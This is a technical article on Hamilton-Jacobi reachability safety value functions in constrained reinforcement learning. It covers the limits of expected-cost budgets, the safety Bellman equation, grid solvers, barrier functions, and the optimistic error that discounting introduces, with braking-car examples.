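# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability value functions as safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning

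## Constrained reinforcement learning and the limits of an average cost

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some other quantity within limits, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle. Since the late 2010s, one line of research has handled this requirement with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which control engineers use to compute the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The agent learns one function that estimates the reward still to come and another, the safety critic, that estimates the worst constraint violation ahead.

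An older formulation, still the most common, assigns a cost to unsafe behavior and asks the agent to keep its average cost under a budget. The case for reachability rests largely on the fact that an agent can stay within such a budget and still sometimes enter unsafe states.

### Rewards, values and critics

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, probabilities P(s' | s, a) for the next state s', a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

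J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ].

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, ..., and the expectation E averages over starting states and randomness in the policy and the environment. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A value function is the same sum starting from a given state: V_r(s) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]. Q_r(s, a) also fixes the first action. The agent doesn't know these functions in advance, so it learns an estimate of them, called the critic, which is usually a neural network. In actor-critic learning, a second network, the actor, represents the policy, and training shifts it towards actions to which the critic assigns high values.

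The critic learns from a consistency condition. On average, the value of a state must equal the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. After each observed step, a temporal-difference update therefore moves V_r(s) towards the target r(s, a) + γV_r(s'), for example by shrinking the squared gap

( V_r(s) − r(s, a) − γV_r(s') )².

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the present state as 10 and the next state as 12, and the step earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so the estimate of 10 moves up. The agent can make this update from samples, without equations of motion. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook treatment.

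### A budget on expected cost

A designer could fold safety into the reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for every dangerous event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty buys which degree of safety. If the penalty is too small the agent learns to accept the damage, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing at all. They recommend a constraint instead, in the form that Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999, the constrained Markov decision process or CMDP. It adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d, and the problem becomes

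maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

Routledge, the publisher of Altman's book, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one chapter covers the control of a single-server queue. Altman mainly had problems like these in mind, rather than robots crashing, and in them the operator cares about a total or an average. The same is true of machine wear and money.

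Energy is a slightly harder case. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. Total consumption is the right quantity to constrain, but its expectation is not quite the right measure, because a car that uses exactly one full battery per trip on average will run out of charge on many trips. An expected cost fits best where low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones, as in a fleet's yearly maintenance bill. The CMDP formulation remains in regular use, for example in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

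The usual way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the constraint with a price λ on each unit of cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d ).

The minimisation raises λ while the average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, once the cost falls below the budget. In practice, the agent trains for a while on the combined signal r − λc, measures its average cost over recent episodes, and adds a small multiple of J_c(π) − d to λ. The penalty is therefore learned during training, so the designer does not have to guess it.

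Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gave the method theoretical support by showing that, for broad classes of CMDP with countably many states, the linear program for the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. The theorem does not cover neural-network policies. The multiplier λ is a single number, so it weights the cost equally in every state. Some later methods, including the one in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), let it vary with the state.

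Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, took a different route. Their algorithm, CPO, picks at each update the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, under two conditions: the estimated cost stays within the budget, and the new policy stays within a small distance δ of the old one. They proved that the true expected cost can then overshoot the budget by at most

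√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. The bound holds at every update during training, which was new for neural-network policies. It is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε comes to about 1,400.

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Over 18 tasks, CPO overshot the budget by 59% as much as an agent trained without the constraint. The Lagrangian methods, which use a single multiplier, largely enforced the budget, overshooting by only 2 to 3% as much as the unconstrained agent, but they earned only between a quarter and a third of its reward.

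The cost limit in those experiments was 25 per 1,000-step episode, and each unsafe step added 1. A robot could therefore satisfy the constraint and still spend 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard or in contact with something fragile.

### Why an average is not a guarantee

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a policy that crashes in 1 episode of 100 has an expected undiscounted cost of 0.01 per episode. It therefore satisfies a constraint that limits expected cost to 0.01, even though the chance of at least one crash over 100 independent episodes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The algorithm is working correctly, because the constraint limits only the mean cost.

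A car that crashes every time from one starting position in a hundred, and never from the others, also has an expected cost of 0.01. An engineer can't tell the two cars apart by their expected cost, but would want to, because the second has a fault that someone could find and fix.

Researchers in different fields have made this complaint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant with a maximum temperature, where a CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating low over many episodes but does not rule out any single instance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds that the cumulative cost can be small even when the cost at one step is very large, if smaller costs at other steps offset it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen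 and colleagues, 2025) rejects the formulation for systems that must never fail, because rare catastrophic failures remain possible on individual runs.

Some methods constrain a stricter statistic, the conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. For the car above, the mean over the worst 1% is 1, compared with 0.01 over all episodes, because every one of those worst episodes is a crash. But a car that crashes once in 10,000 episodes also scores 0.01 on this measure, so the same problem remains for rarer crashes.

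Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) observe in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the budget takes either tuning or prior familiarity with the environment. Discounting makes the choice harder. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular constraint for avoiding unsafe states, which requires the expected discounted number of visits to them to stay under a budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds 0.99^500, or about 0.007, to that number. A car that crashes at step 500 of every episode therefore meets a budget of 0.01.

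In theory, a cost budget of zero solves this problem. If the cost is 1 in states that violate the constraint and 0 elsewhere, the total is zero only if the cost is zero at every step. A zero budget therefore turns the limit on the total into a requirement on every step, as *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A zero budget works only for states that can meet it. Suppose that one starting position in a hundred puts the car too close to a wall to stop. No policy then has an expected cost of zero, so the constrained problem has no solution. The multiplier λ increases as long as the average cost is positive, so it grows without bound. Because the same λ applies in every state, the reward counts for less and less against any estimated risk of a crash, however slight, even in the 99 harmless positions. A designer who wants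 a zero budget must first know which states can satisfy it, and the CMDP does not identify them.

### Safe now and safe for ever

The requirement on every step has a direct formulation. A constraint function h assigns a number to each state, at most zero when the constraint holds and positive when the state violates it. The statewise constraint is then

h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

The states where h is at most zero form the constraint set, and all others form the failure set. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2023) describes state-wise constraints as among the most common in real applications and among the hardest to enforce, and gives autonomous driving and robot manipulation as examples.

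The difficulty is that the constraint function h describes only the present state. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and h is minus that distance. The brakes can slow the car by at most 10 m/s². The reward is minus the square of the braking effort, so the agent gets more reward by braking less.

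At 20 metres per second the car needs 20 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). At a distance of 25 metres it can still avoid the obstacle if the policy brakes hard within the next quarter of a second. At 15 metres the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second even under full braking. Yet h equals −15 there and stays negative until just before the impact, so the state currently counts as safe even though no policy can keep it safe.

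Planning a few steps ahead does not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues also simulated a controller that plans five steps (half a second) ahead and respects the constraint at each planned step. Its early plans contain no collision, so it brakes too gently, and when the obstacle comes within the planning horizon, the car can no longer stop in time.

A cap on the cost of each executed action, such as the one in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a similar gap when the cost counts only violations that have already happened. The fatal action here is failing to brake at 20 metres, which has zero cost at that moment.

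The agent needs a quantity that accounts for the whole future. The CMDP offers one candidate, the cost critic, with a cost of 1 for each violation. Without randomness, its true value at a state is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint from that state onwards, and Yang and colleagues accept it as a valid test. But the test is awkward for a learned function, because every safe state has the same value, zero, whether the car is just short of the point of no return or a kilometre away. An estimate of 0.003 could be a small network error or a crash 578 steps ahead, discounted at 0.99 per step.

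For the braking car, the stopping distance is a better test that takes one line of arithmetic and also gives a margin. No such formula exists for a walking robot or for a machine whose equations of motion nobody has written down. The general problem is to find a function of the current state that shows whether some policy can satisfy the constraint forever.

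## The safety value function computed from known dynamics, to 2017

For the braking car, the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle equals the largest value that h will reach if the car brakes as hard as it can. If this value is negative, the car stops short of the obstacle. Control engineers define safety by this largest future value of h. The definition doesn't require a formula for stopping distance, so it applies to any machine with known equations of motion.

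Suppose that nothing in the motion is random, so that the state s and the action a determine the next state s' = f(s, a). A policy π then fixes the whole trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, ... from a starting state s_0 = s. The safety value function of that policy is the worst constraint value along the trajectory, and the optimal safety value function V_h* is the lowest worst value that any policy can achieve:

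V_h^π(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t),

V_h*(s) = min over π of V_h^π(s).

A reward value function sums the rewards from every step, whereas V_h* is the value of h at the worst step, with no discount. A crash after 500 steps therefore counts as much as a crash after five. If h is minus the distance to an obstacle in metres, a value of −3 means that the best policy never comes closer than three metres.

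### The sign test and the safety Bellman equation

The largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy never violates the constraint. It is exactly the set where V_h* is at most zero, and the proof is short. If V_h*(s) ≤ 0, the policy that attains the minimum has h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step, so s belongs to the set. Conversely, if some policy satisfies the constraint for ever from s, its largest h is at most zero, and the minimum over all policies cannot be larger. (A policy that attains the minimum exists if there are finitely many actions, or if the actions form a closed and bounded range and both f and h are continuous.)

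To compute V_h*, split the trajectory into the present state and everything after it. The agent can't change h(s) any more, so its choice of action affects only the rest:

V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V_h*(f(s, a)) }.

This is the safety Bellman equation. It implies that V_h* is never below h, so the largest feasible set lies inside the constraint set. It also implies that from every state in the largest feasible set, at least one action keeps the system in the set. Control theorists call a set with this property control invariant. The largest feasible set is the largest control invariant set that satisfies the constraint, which they call the viability kernel. Fixing the first action gives Q_h*(s, a) = max{ h(s), V_h*(f(s, a)) }, which is at most zero for a feasible action.

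The equation alone does not determine V_h*. If h never exceeds 100, the constant function V = 100 satisfies it too, although by that function every state is doomed. An engineer who knows f can avoid the false solutions by starting from V = h and applying the right-hand side again and again. After k rounds the result is the lowest achievable worst value over the next k steps, and it rises towards V_h*. (Methods that learn from samples add a discount factor instead.)

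### From steps to continuous motion

Physical systems move continuously, according to a differential equation ds/dt = f(s, a). Let V(s, t) be the lowest achievable worst value of h between time t and a final time T. Over a short interval δ the recursion becomes

V(s, t) ≈ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s + δ f(s, a), t + δ) }.

To first order, the later value exceeds the present one by δ( ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(s, a) ), where ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. Subtracting V(s, t) from both sides leaves zero as the maximum of two terms, and dividing one of them by the positive number δ does not change that. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality, which Ganai and colleagues state with the same sign:

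0 = max{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of ∇V · f(s, a) }, with V(s, T) = h(s).

Both terms must be at most zero, and at least one must equal zero. Since h − V is at most zero, V is never below the present constraint value h. The other term is the rate at which V changes under the best action, so some action can keep V from rising. Where V is above h, the worst moment lies ahead and this rate is zero, so V stays constant along the best trajectory until that moment. Where V equals h, the worst moment is now, and V may fall afterwards.

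If V converges as the final time T increases, its limit does not depend on t. The time derivative is then zero, and the equation becomes 0 = max{ h − V, min over a of ∇V · f }.

### A car and a wall

Let the braking car have speed v, distance d from a wall and any braking rate a from 0 to b. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate a, until the car stands still. With h = −d, full braking gives

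V_h*(d, v) = v²/(2b) − d.

Let b be 5 m/s², as on a wet road, and v be 20 m/s, so that the stopping distance is 40 metres. At d = 50, the constraint value is −50 and V_h* is −10, because the car can stop ten metres short of the wall. At d = 30, the constraint value is −30 but V_h* is +10, because the equations do not include the wall's resistance and the car comes to rest ten metres beyond it.

The formula should satisfy the variational inequality. Its slope is −1 in d and v/b in v, so V changes at the rate

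∇V · f = (−1)(−v) + (v/b)(−a) = v(1 − a/b).

Full braking makes this rate zero, and any weaker braking makes it positive while the car moves. The other term, h − V, is −v²/(2b), which is never positive, so the maximum of the two is zero, as required. The rate also measures how fast the car uses up its margin. A car coasting at 20 m/s loses 20 metres of margin per second, so from d = 50 it has half a second before it must brake fully.

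How far ahead must the calculation look? For finite horizons the values at 20 m/s are these:

| Horizon | V at d = 30 m | V at d = 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −30 | −50 |
| 1 s | −12.5 | −32.5 |
| 2 s | 0 | −20 |
| 3 s | +7.5 | −12.5 |
| 4 s or more | +10 | −10 |

With a horizon of one second, the car at 30 metres still has a negative value, even though it cannot avoid a crash. The values stop changing once the horizon reaches four seconds, which is how long the car takes to stop.

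V_h* also defines a policy, which takes the minimising action in every state. For the car, this means braking fully even a kilometre from the wall. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that this policy is often too restrictive to use alongside another controller, and that engineers commonly apply it only when the value is close to zero. V_h* is much more useful for testing states and actions than for choosing actions.

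### A disturbance that plays against the controller

Wind, slippery roads and modelling errors all change the motion. Reachability analysis usually assumes nothing about their probabilities, only a bound on their size, and treats them as an opponent who picks the worst disturbance w within the bound. The controller minimises the largest future h while the opponent maximises it, and the variational inequality takes the form named after Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of such differential games:

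0 = max{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of max over w of ∇V · f(s, a, w) }.

If the road can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s², the worst case is a constant 1 m/s² reduction. The stopping distance from 20 m/s then rises from 40 to 50 metres, and the car at d = 50 has a value of zero instead of −10.

In the formula, the opponent chooses w after seeing a. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, let the opponent respond to the controller's actions up to and including the present one. Any unfairness then enlarges the set of unsafe states, which is the safer error. They explain that if both sides had to fix their whole plans in advance, the answer would not apply to a controller that reacts to the state, and that an opponent who knew the controller's future actions would be unrealistically strong.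 Their choice still makes the result somewhat pessimistic, because the opponent can change an unknown but constant quantity, such as the weight of the car's load, from one instant to the next.

With an opponent, the sign test can fail when the value is exactly zero. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the 2005 theorem. A point drifts at constant speed towards an obstacle that is a single point. The controller can push it sideways at any speed up to 1, while the opponent must push it left or right at speed exactly 1. By switching direction rapidly, the opponent can bring the point as close to the obstacle as it likes, so the value is zero and the starting state is unsafe under the theorem. Yet the controller can always avoid a hit by waiting until the opponent's pushes have moved the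 point slightly to one side and then pushing the same way.

Hirsch and colleagues repair the theorem with two conditions. The opponent's available velocities must form a convex set, which here means the opponent could also push at any speed in between, and the failure set must include its boundary. A state is then safe exactly when its value is strictly on the safe side of zero. The constraint h ≤ 0 fails the second condition because it allows states with h = 0, so with a disturbance a state of value zero may be safe or unsafe. They add that practitioners need not worry about this. A designer who wants to avoid the ambiguity can require a small negative margin.

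### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The braking car's value function is smooth, but most are not. A car heading straight for a pillar, for example, can pass it on either side. Its safety value is the smaller of two numbers, one for swerving left and one for swerving right, and the function has a ridge along the line where the two are equal. The gradient does not exist on the ridge, so the variational inequality cannot be checked there.

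Ignoring the points where the value function is not differentiable admits false solutions. For example, a simpler equation requires a function on the interval from −1 to 1 to have slope +1 or −1 wherever it has a slope, and to be zero at both ends. The distance to the nearer end, which has one peak in the middle, meets these conditions, but so does a sawtooth with many small teeth.

In the early 1980s, Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions settled which solution to keep. Their definition requires that, at a kink, the slope of every smooth function touching the candidate from above or below satisfy an inequality. In the example, this allows peaks but not valleys, so the distance function is the only solution left. The name "viscosity solution" comes from another method that gives the same answer. This method adds a small diffusion term to the equation, which acts like viscosity in a fluid,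 solves for the resulting smooth function, and lets the diffusion shrink to zero.

In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) prove that the value function for the safety problem is the only continuous viscosity solution, even when obstacles move. They treat avoidance as one of five standard tasks, which also include reaching a target while avoiding obstacles.

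### From pursuit games to a general method

Isaacs had calculated by hand the positions from which a pursuer can catch an evader. In the late 1990s, researchers extended this kind of analysis to safe control. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999), in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, considered systems that mix continuous motion with switches between modes, such as a steam boiler and an aircraft's flight management system. They first computed the least restrictive class of controllers that keep the system safe, then optimised efficiency within that class. Constrained reinforcement learning with a safety critic also puts safety before performance.

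The equations took longer to get right. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the formulation of 1999 and 2000 could produce discontinuous solutions, which are hard to compute accurately, and a replacement from 2000 and 2001 worked numerically but gave wrong answers for some nonconvex problems. Lygeros (2002), in *On the relation of reachability to minimum cost optimal control*, connected reachability to viscosity solutions for problems in which the cost is the extreme value of a function along the trajectory. (Control papers mostly give safe states positive values, so there the extreme is a minimum and the controller maximises it.)

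Mitchell and colleagues (2005) proved the version with an opponent by letting the opponent freeze the motion at any moment. Without freezing, a game that scores only the final state would miss a vehicle that passes through an obstacle and comes out on the other side. With it, the opponent can hold the trajectory inside the failure set until the end. They showed that the frozen and the original game have the same unsafe states, which they called the backward reachable set. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use that term only for states that lead to failure at exactly the final time, and speak of a backward reachable tube when failure can come at any time up to then. The tube is the relevant set for safety. Over an unlimited horizon, the states outside it form the largest feasible set, apart from the difficulty at zero.

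Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and others had been developing since the 1970s, characterizes the same set without a value function. The set contains the starting states from which at least one trajectory satisfies the constraints forever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) equates the backward reachable tube with the "unviability kernel". Mitchell and colleagues concede that viability methods handle some discontinuous dynamics and can guarantee the direction of their numerical error, neither of which their own solver could do. But viability methods locate the boundary only to the nearest grid cell and give no information about a safe state except that it is safe. A value function also gives a margin and, through its gradient, a direction in which to steer.

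### The grid and its cost

To compute V numerically, the solver lays a grid over the state space and sets V equal to h at every grid point. It then works backwards in small time steps. At each step, it estimates the gradient at every point from neighbouring points, finds the best action and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and updates V. It stops when the values no longer change. The best action is often easy to find. For a vehicle with a bounded turn rate, it is to turn at the maximum rate, left or right depending on the sign of one component of the gradient.

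Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on two aircraft flying level, one of which tries to come too close to the other. The state has three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading, and the exact answer can be derived from game theory. The computed boundary was compared with about 240,000 points on the true boundary, and the average error was under 3% of a grid cell and the largest about one cell. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, had already run such comparisons on sets with sharp corners in two and three dimensions. The error can have either sign, so the computed safe set may be slightly too large.

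The method's precomputed sets also detected every potential conflict in roughly 1,600 examples of real traffic from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, with three false alarms.

The computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional problem has a million cells, which is easy to handle, but four dimensions need 10^8 cells and six need 10^12. At four bytes per cell, a single copy of the six-dimensional function fills four terabytes, and the solver must update all of it at every time step. A drone with three coordinates each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate has twelve dimensions and would need 10^24 cells. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only about one and a half more dimensions.

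In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues described computation in one to three dimensions as interactive and in four to five as slow but feasible. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six. A coarser grid makes six dimensions possible. With 20 points per dimension, the grid has 64 million cells, but the points are about five metres apart on a 100-metre road.

By 2017, several methods could get around the limit for systems with a suitable structure. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split a system into smaller ones, solve each on its own grid and combine the results, with examples for drone models of six and ten dimensions. When the smaller systems do not separate cleanly, a method can treat the variables that link them as disturbances, which keeps the answer safe but makes it more conservative. For linear systems, the Hopf formula gives the value at a single state without a grid.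 They also report early attempts to represent the value function with neural networks, which needed less memory than grids but had so far covered only two and three dimensions. Work on direct solvers continues, as in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), which presents a real-time solver for graphics processors.

### Barrier functions and safety indices

An engineer who can't compute V_h* can try to guess a simpler function that does part of its job. A control barrier function B is such a guess. Its safe states are those with B(s) ≤ 0, all of which must satisfy the constraint, and in each of them some action must keep B from rising too fast:

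min over a of ∇B · f(s, a) ≤ −κB(s), for a constant κ > 0.

With κ = 0.5 per second, B may rise by at most 5 per second where it equals −10, by 0.5 per second where it equals −1, and not at all at zero. A controller that respects this limit can approach the boundary but never cross it. For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so solving a small optimisation problem gives the permitted action closest to the one another controller proposes. This computation runs in real time even in high dimensions and is one way to build a safety filter.

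Guessing a suitable function is hard, and the constraint function itself usually fails. For the car, −d rises at rate v regardless of braking at that instant, so no action satisfies the condition when the car is one metre from the wall at 20 m/s.

A driver's rule of thumb, a headway of at least six seconds, does better. It corresponds to B = 6v − d. Under full braking at 5 m/s², B changes at the rate v − 30, so the condition holds at every speed up to 30 m/s. But at 20 m/s the rule requires 120 metres, although 40 is enough to stop. A three-second headway requires only 60 metres, and every state that satisfies it at speeds up to 30 m/s is feasible. It still fails as a barrier function, because a car that starts at 30 m/s with 90 metres left and brakes fully is travelling at 25 m/s with 62.5 metres left after one second, which is less than three seconds of headway.

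A valid barrier function certifies a control invariant set inside the constraint set. Choi and colleagues observe that no such set can extend beyond the largest one, which V_h* defines. In many cases, a handcrafted function certifies a strictly smaller set. A function that ignores limits on the controls can also leave the controller with no permitted action.

Safety indices, a related tool from robotics, have the same weakness. A safety index φ usually combines h with its rate of change, as in φ = kv − d for the car, and the designer tunes the weight k. Whenever φ is zero or more, some action must make it fall at a minimum rate, but the condition doesn't limit the rise of φ elsewhere. The designer again has to find a function for which such an action always exists, and a cautious k excludes safe states. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) still describes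 constructing a valid barrier function for a general nonlinear system as potentially difficult.

Choi and colleagues combined the two approaches by computing the barrier function instead of guessing it. Their control barrier-value function takes the same minimum over controls of a maximum over time, but multiplies h by a positive weight that grows exponentially along the trajectory. Because the weight doesn't change the sign of h, the function recovers the whole viability kernel. The weight's growth builds in the limit on how fast the system may approach the boundary. The computation still runs on a grid over the state space, and *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) notes that it also suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

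## Discounting and learning the safety value function from samples, from 2018

The obvious way for a reinforcement learning agent to learn V_h* without a grid or equations of motion is to use the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation as the target of a temporal-difference update. However, the equation also has false solutions, and an agent whose estimate starts near one may never move away from it.

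### Why repeated updates can settle on a wrong answer

Let B stand for one round of updates in every state:

B[V](s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

A fixed point of B is a function that B leaves unchanged. V_h* is a fixed point, and so is any constant above the largest value of h, as Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

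The equation also has less obvious false solutions. Suppose a car is parked three metres from a wall and its best action is to stay parked. Its next state is the same as its present state, so the equation becomes V = max{−3, V}, which holds for any V of −3 or more. If a neural network's random initial weights give this state the value +2, each update will reproduce +2. The false alarm then spreads to every state from which parking here is the only way to avoid a crash.

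A neural network can start with low value estimates, as a grid solver does with V = h, but correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states, so overestimates can appear at any point in training.

The discount factor γ makes it easier to learn about rewards. Suppose that two estimates V and W of future reward differ by at most D in any state. After one round of updates towards r + γV' and r + γW', they differ by at most γD. The update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference by a fixed factor below one. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated rounds converge to it from any start. With γ = 0.99, the error at least halves every 69 rounds. B is not a contraction, since the constants 100 and 200 are still 100 apart after any number of rounds.

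### Two discounted equations

The simplest fix would be to multiply the constraint value t steps ahead by γ^t, but Akametalu and colleagues rejected this. Discounting should make later events count for less, but multiplying a negative (safe) h by γ^t moves it up towards zero. In a maximum over time, a safe moment in the distant future would then count for more than a safe moment now.

They therefore clip h to a range from −L to L and discount h + L, which is never negative. In terms of V, their equation is

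V(s) + L = max{ h(s) + L, γ min over a of [ V(f(s, a)) + L ] }.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning with a different equation, which needs no L:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

This is the discounted safety Bellman equation that most later work uses. The proof that it contracts takes a few lines. Call its right-hand side F[V](s) and compare F[V] with F[W]. The term (1 − γ)h(s) is the same in both and cancels. Taking the maximum with the same number h(s) cannot widen a gap, since |max{c, x} − max{c, y}| ≤ |x − y|. Nor can minimising over actions, because the two minima differ by no more than the largest difference for any single action. Hence

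|F[V](s) − F[W](s)| ≤ γ max over a of |V(f(s, a)) − W(f(s, a))| ≤ γ ‖V − W‖,

where ‖V − W‖ is the largest difference over all states. For the parked car the equation now reads V = −3(1 − γ) + γ max{−3, V}, and −3 is the only solution.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends at the present step and the value is h(s). Otherwise, the value is the larger of h(s) and the value of the next state. This interpretation holds for one step at a time, but it does not make V the expected worst value up to a random stopping time. The equation compares h(s) with the next state's value, which is already an average over ending and continuing, instead of finding the worst value for each stopping time and then averaging. If h takes the values 0, −1 and then +1 forever, and γ is 0.5, the equation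 gives 0 in the first state, while the expected worst value is 0.25.

Contraction also helps when the dynamics are known, because the solver can start from any function, including the solution to a similar problem. Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a point mass that had to keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at or below 3. On a 161 by 161 grid, starting from zero everywhere gave the same solution as the usual start to within 0.0003. They could also use policy iteration, which evaluates one policy fully before improving it. With 500 candidate actions, this took 9.8 seconds, compared with 65.3 for ordinary value iteration, but preparing the transition matrices raised the total to 326 seconds.

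### What discounting costs

Both equations have a unique solution, but it is not V_h*. Let V_γ be the solution of the discounted safety Bellman equation. Applying F to the true function gives

F[V_h*](s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ V_h*(s) ≤ V_h*(s),

because the maximum inside F is V_h*(s) itself and h never exceeds V_h*. F also preserves order: if one function is nowhere above another, the same holds after a round of updates. Each further round therefore stays at or below V_h*. The rounds converge to V_γ, so V_γ ≤ V_h* in every state.

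The set where V_γ ≤ 0 therefore contains the whole largest feasible set, where V_h* ≤ 0, and may also contain infeasible states. The error is always optimistic, which is dangerous because infeasible states can be classified as feasible. Akametalu and colleagues proved the same for their own equation.

A chain of states shows how large the error can be. Let h equal −1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, after which h stays at +1 for ever. The true value is +1 in every state of the chain. In the failure state V_γ is also +1. One step earlier it is −(1 − γ) + γ, and each further step back multiplies V_γ + 1 by γ, so that

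V_γ = 2γ^k − 1.

This value is negative once γ^k falls below one half. With γ = 0.99, an agent that uses the sign of V_γ to judge safety treats an inevitable failure as avoidable if it is 69 or more steps away. The threshold is 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 693 for γ = 0.999. A robot that acts 50 times per second takes 69 steps in about 1.4 seconds. More data or training can't remove this error, because it is present in the exact solution V_γ.

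The scale of h also matters. If h is −m before the failure and +p after it, then V_γ = (m + p)γ^k − m at k steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, m = 10 and p = 1, the sign is wrong ten steps before the failure. With m = 1 and p = 9, it is correct up to 229 steps before. The true feasible set is the same in both cases because it depends only on the sign of h. A designer can therefore get an earlier warning by making h rise steeply when a violation occurs, although such a function may be harder for a network to fit.

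In the chain, h gives no hint of the coming failure, and the two discounted equations have the same solution (for L = 1). They differ when h rises gradually. Rewriting both in the same form shows why:

- Akametalu and colleagues: V(s) = max{ h(s), γ min V' − (1 − γ)L }
- Fisac and colleagues: V(s) = max{ h(s), γ min V' + (1 − γ)h(s) }

Here V' is the value of the next state. Each equation mixes V' with a small share of a lower value. The 2018 equation uses −L, the lowest value h can take, and the 2019 equation uses h(s), the value of h at the current state. Since h(s) is never below −L, the 2019 equation always gives the higher, less optimistic value.

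For example, the car on the wet road needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the agent acts every 0.1 seconds and L is 100 metres. For each solution, the table gives the distance at which the value reaches zero, which is the distance that the solution treats as enough to stop in.

| γ per step | Mixing in −L (2018) | Mixing in h(s) (2019) | True stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 m | 14 m | 40 m |
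| 0.99 | 8 m | 35 m | 40 m |
| 0.999 | 36 m | 39.5 m | 40 m |

With γ = 0.99, the 2019 equation misclassifies only cars between 35 and 40 metres from the wall. A car at 37 metres has a negative value, which marks it as safe, but it needs three more metres than that to stop.

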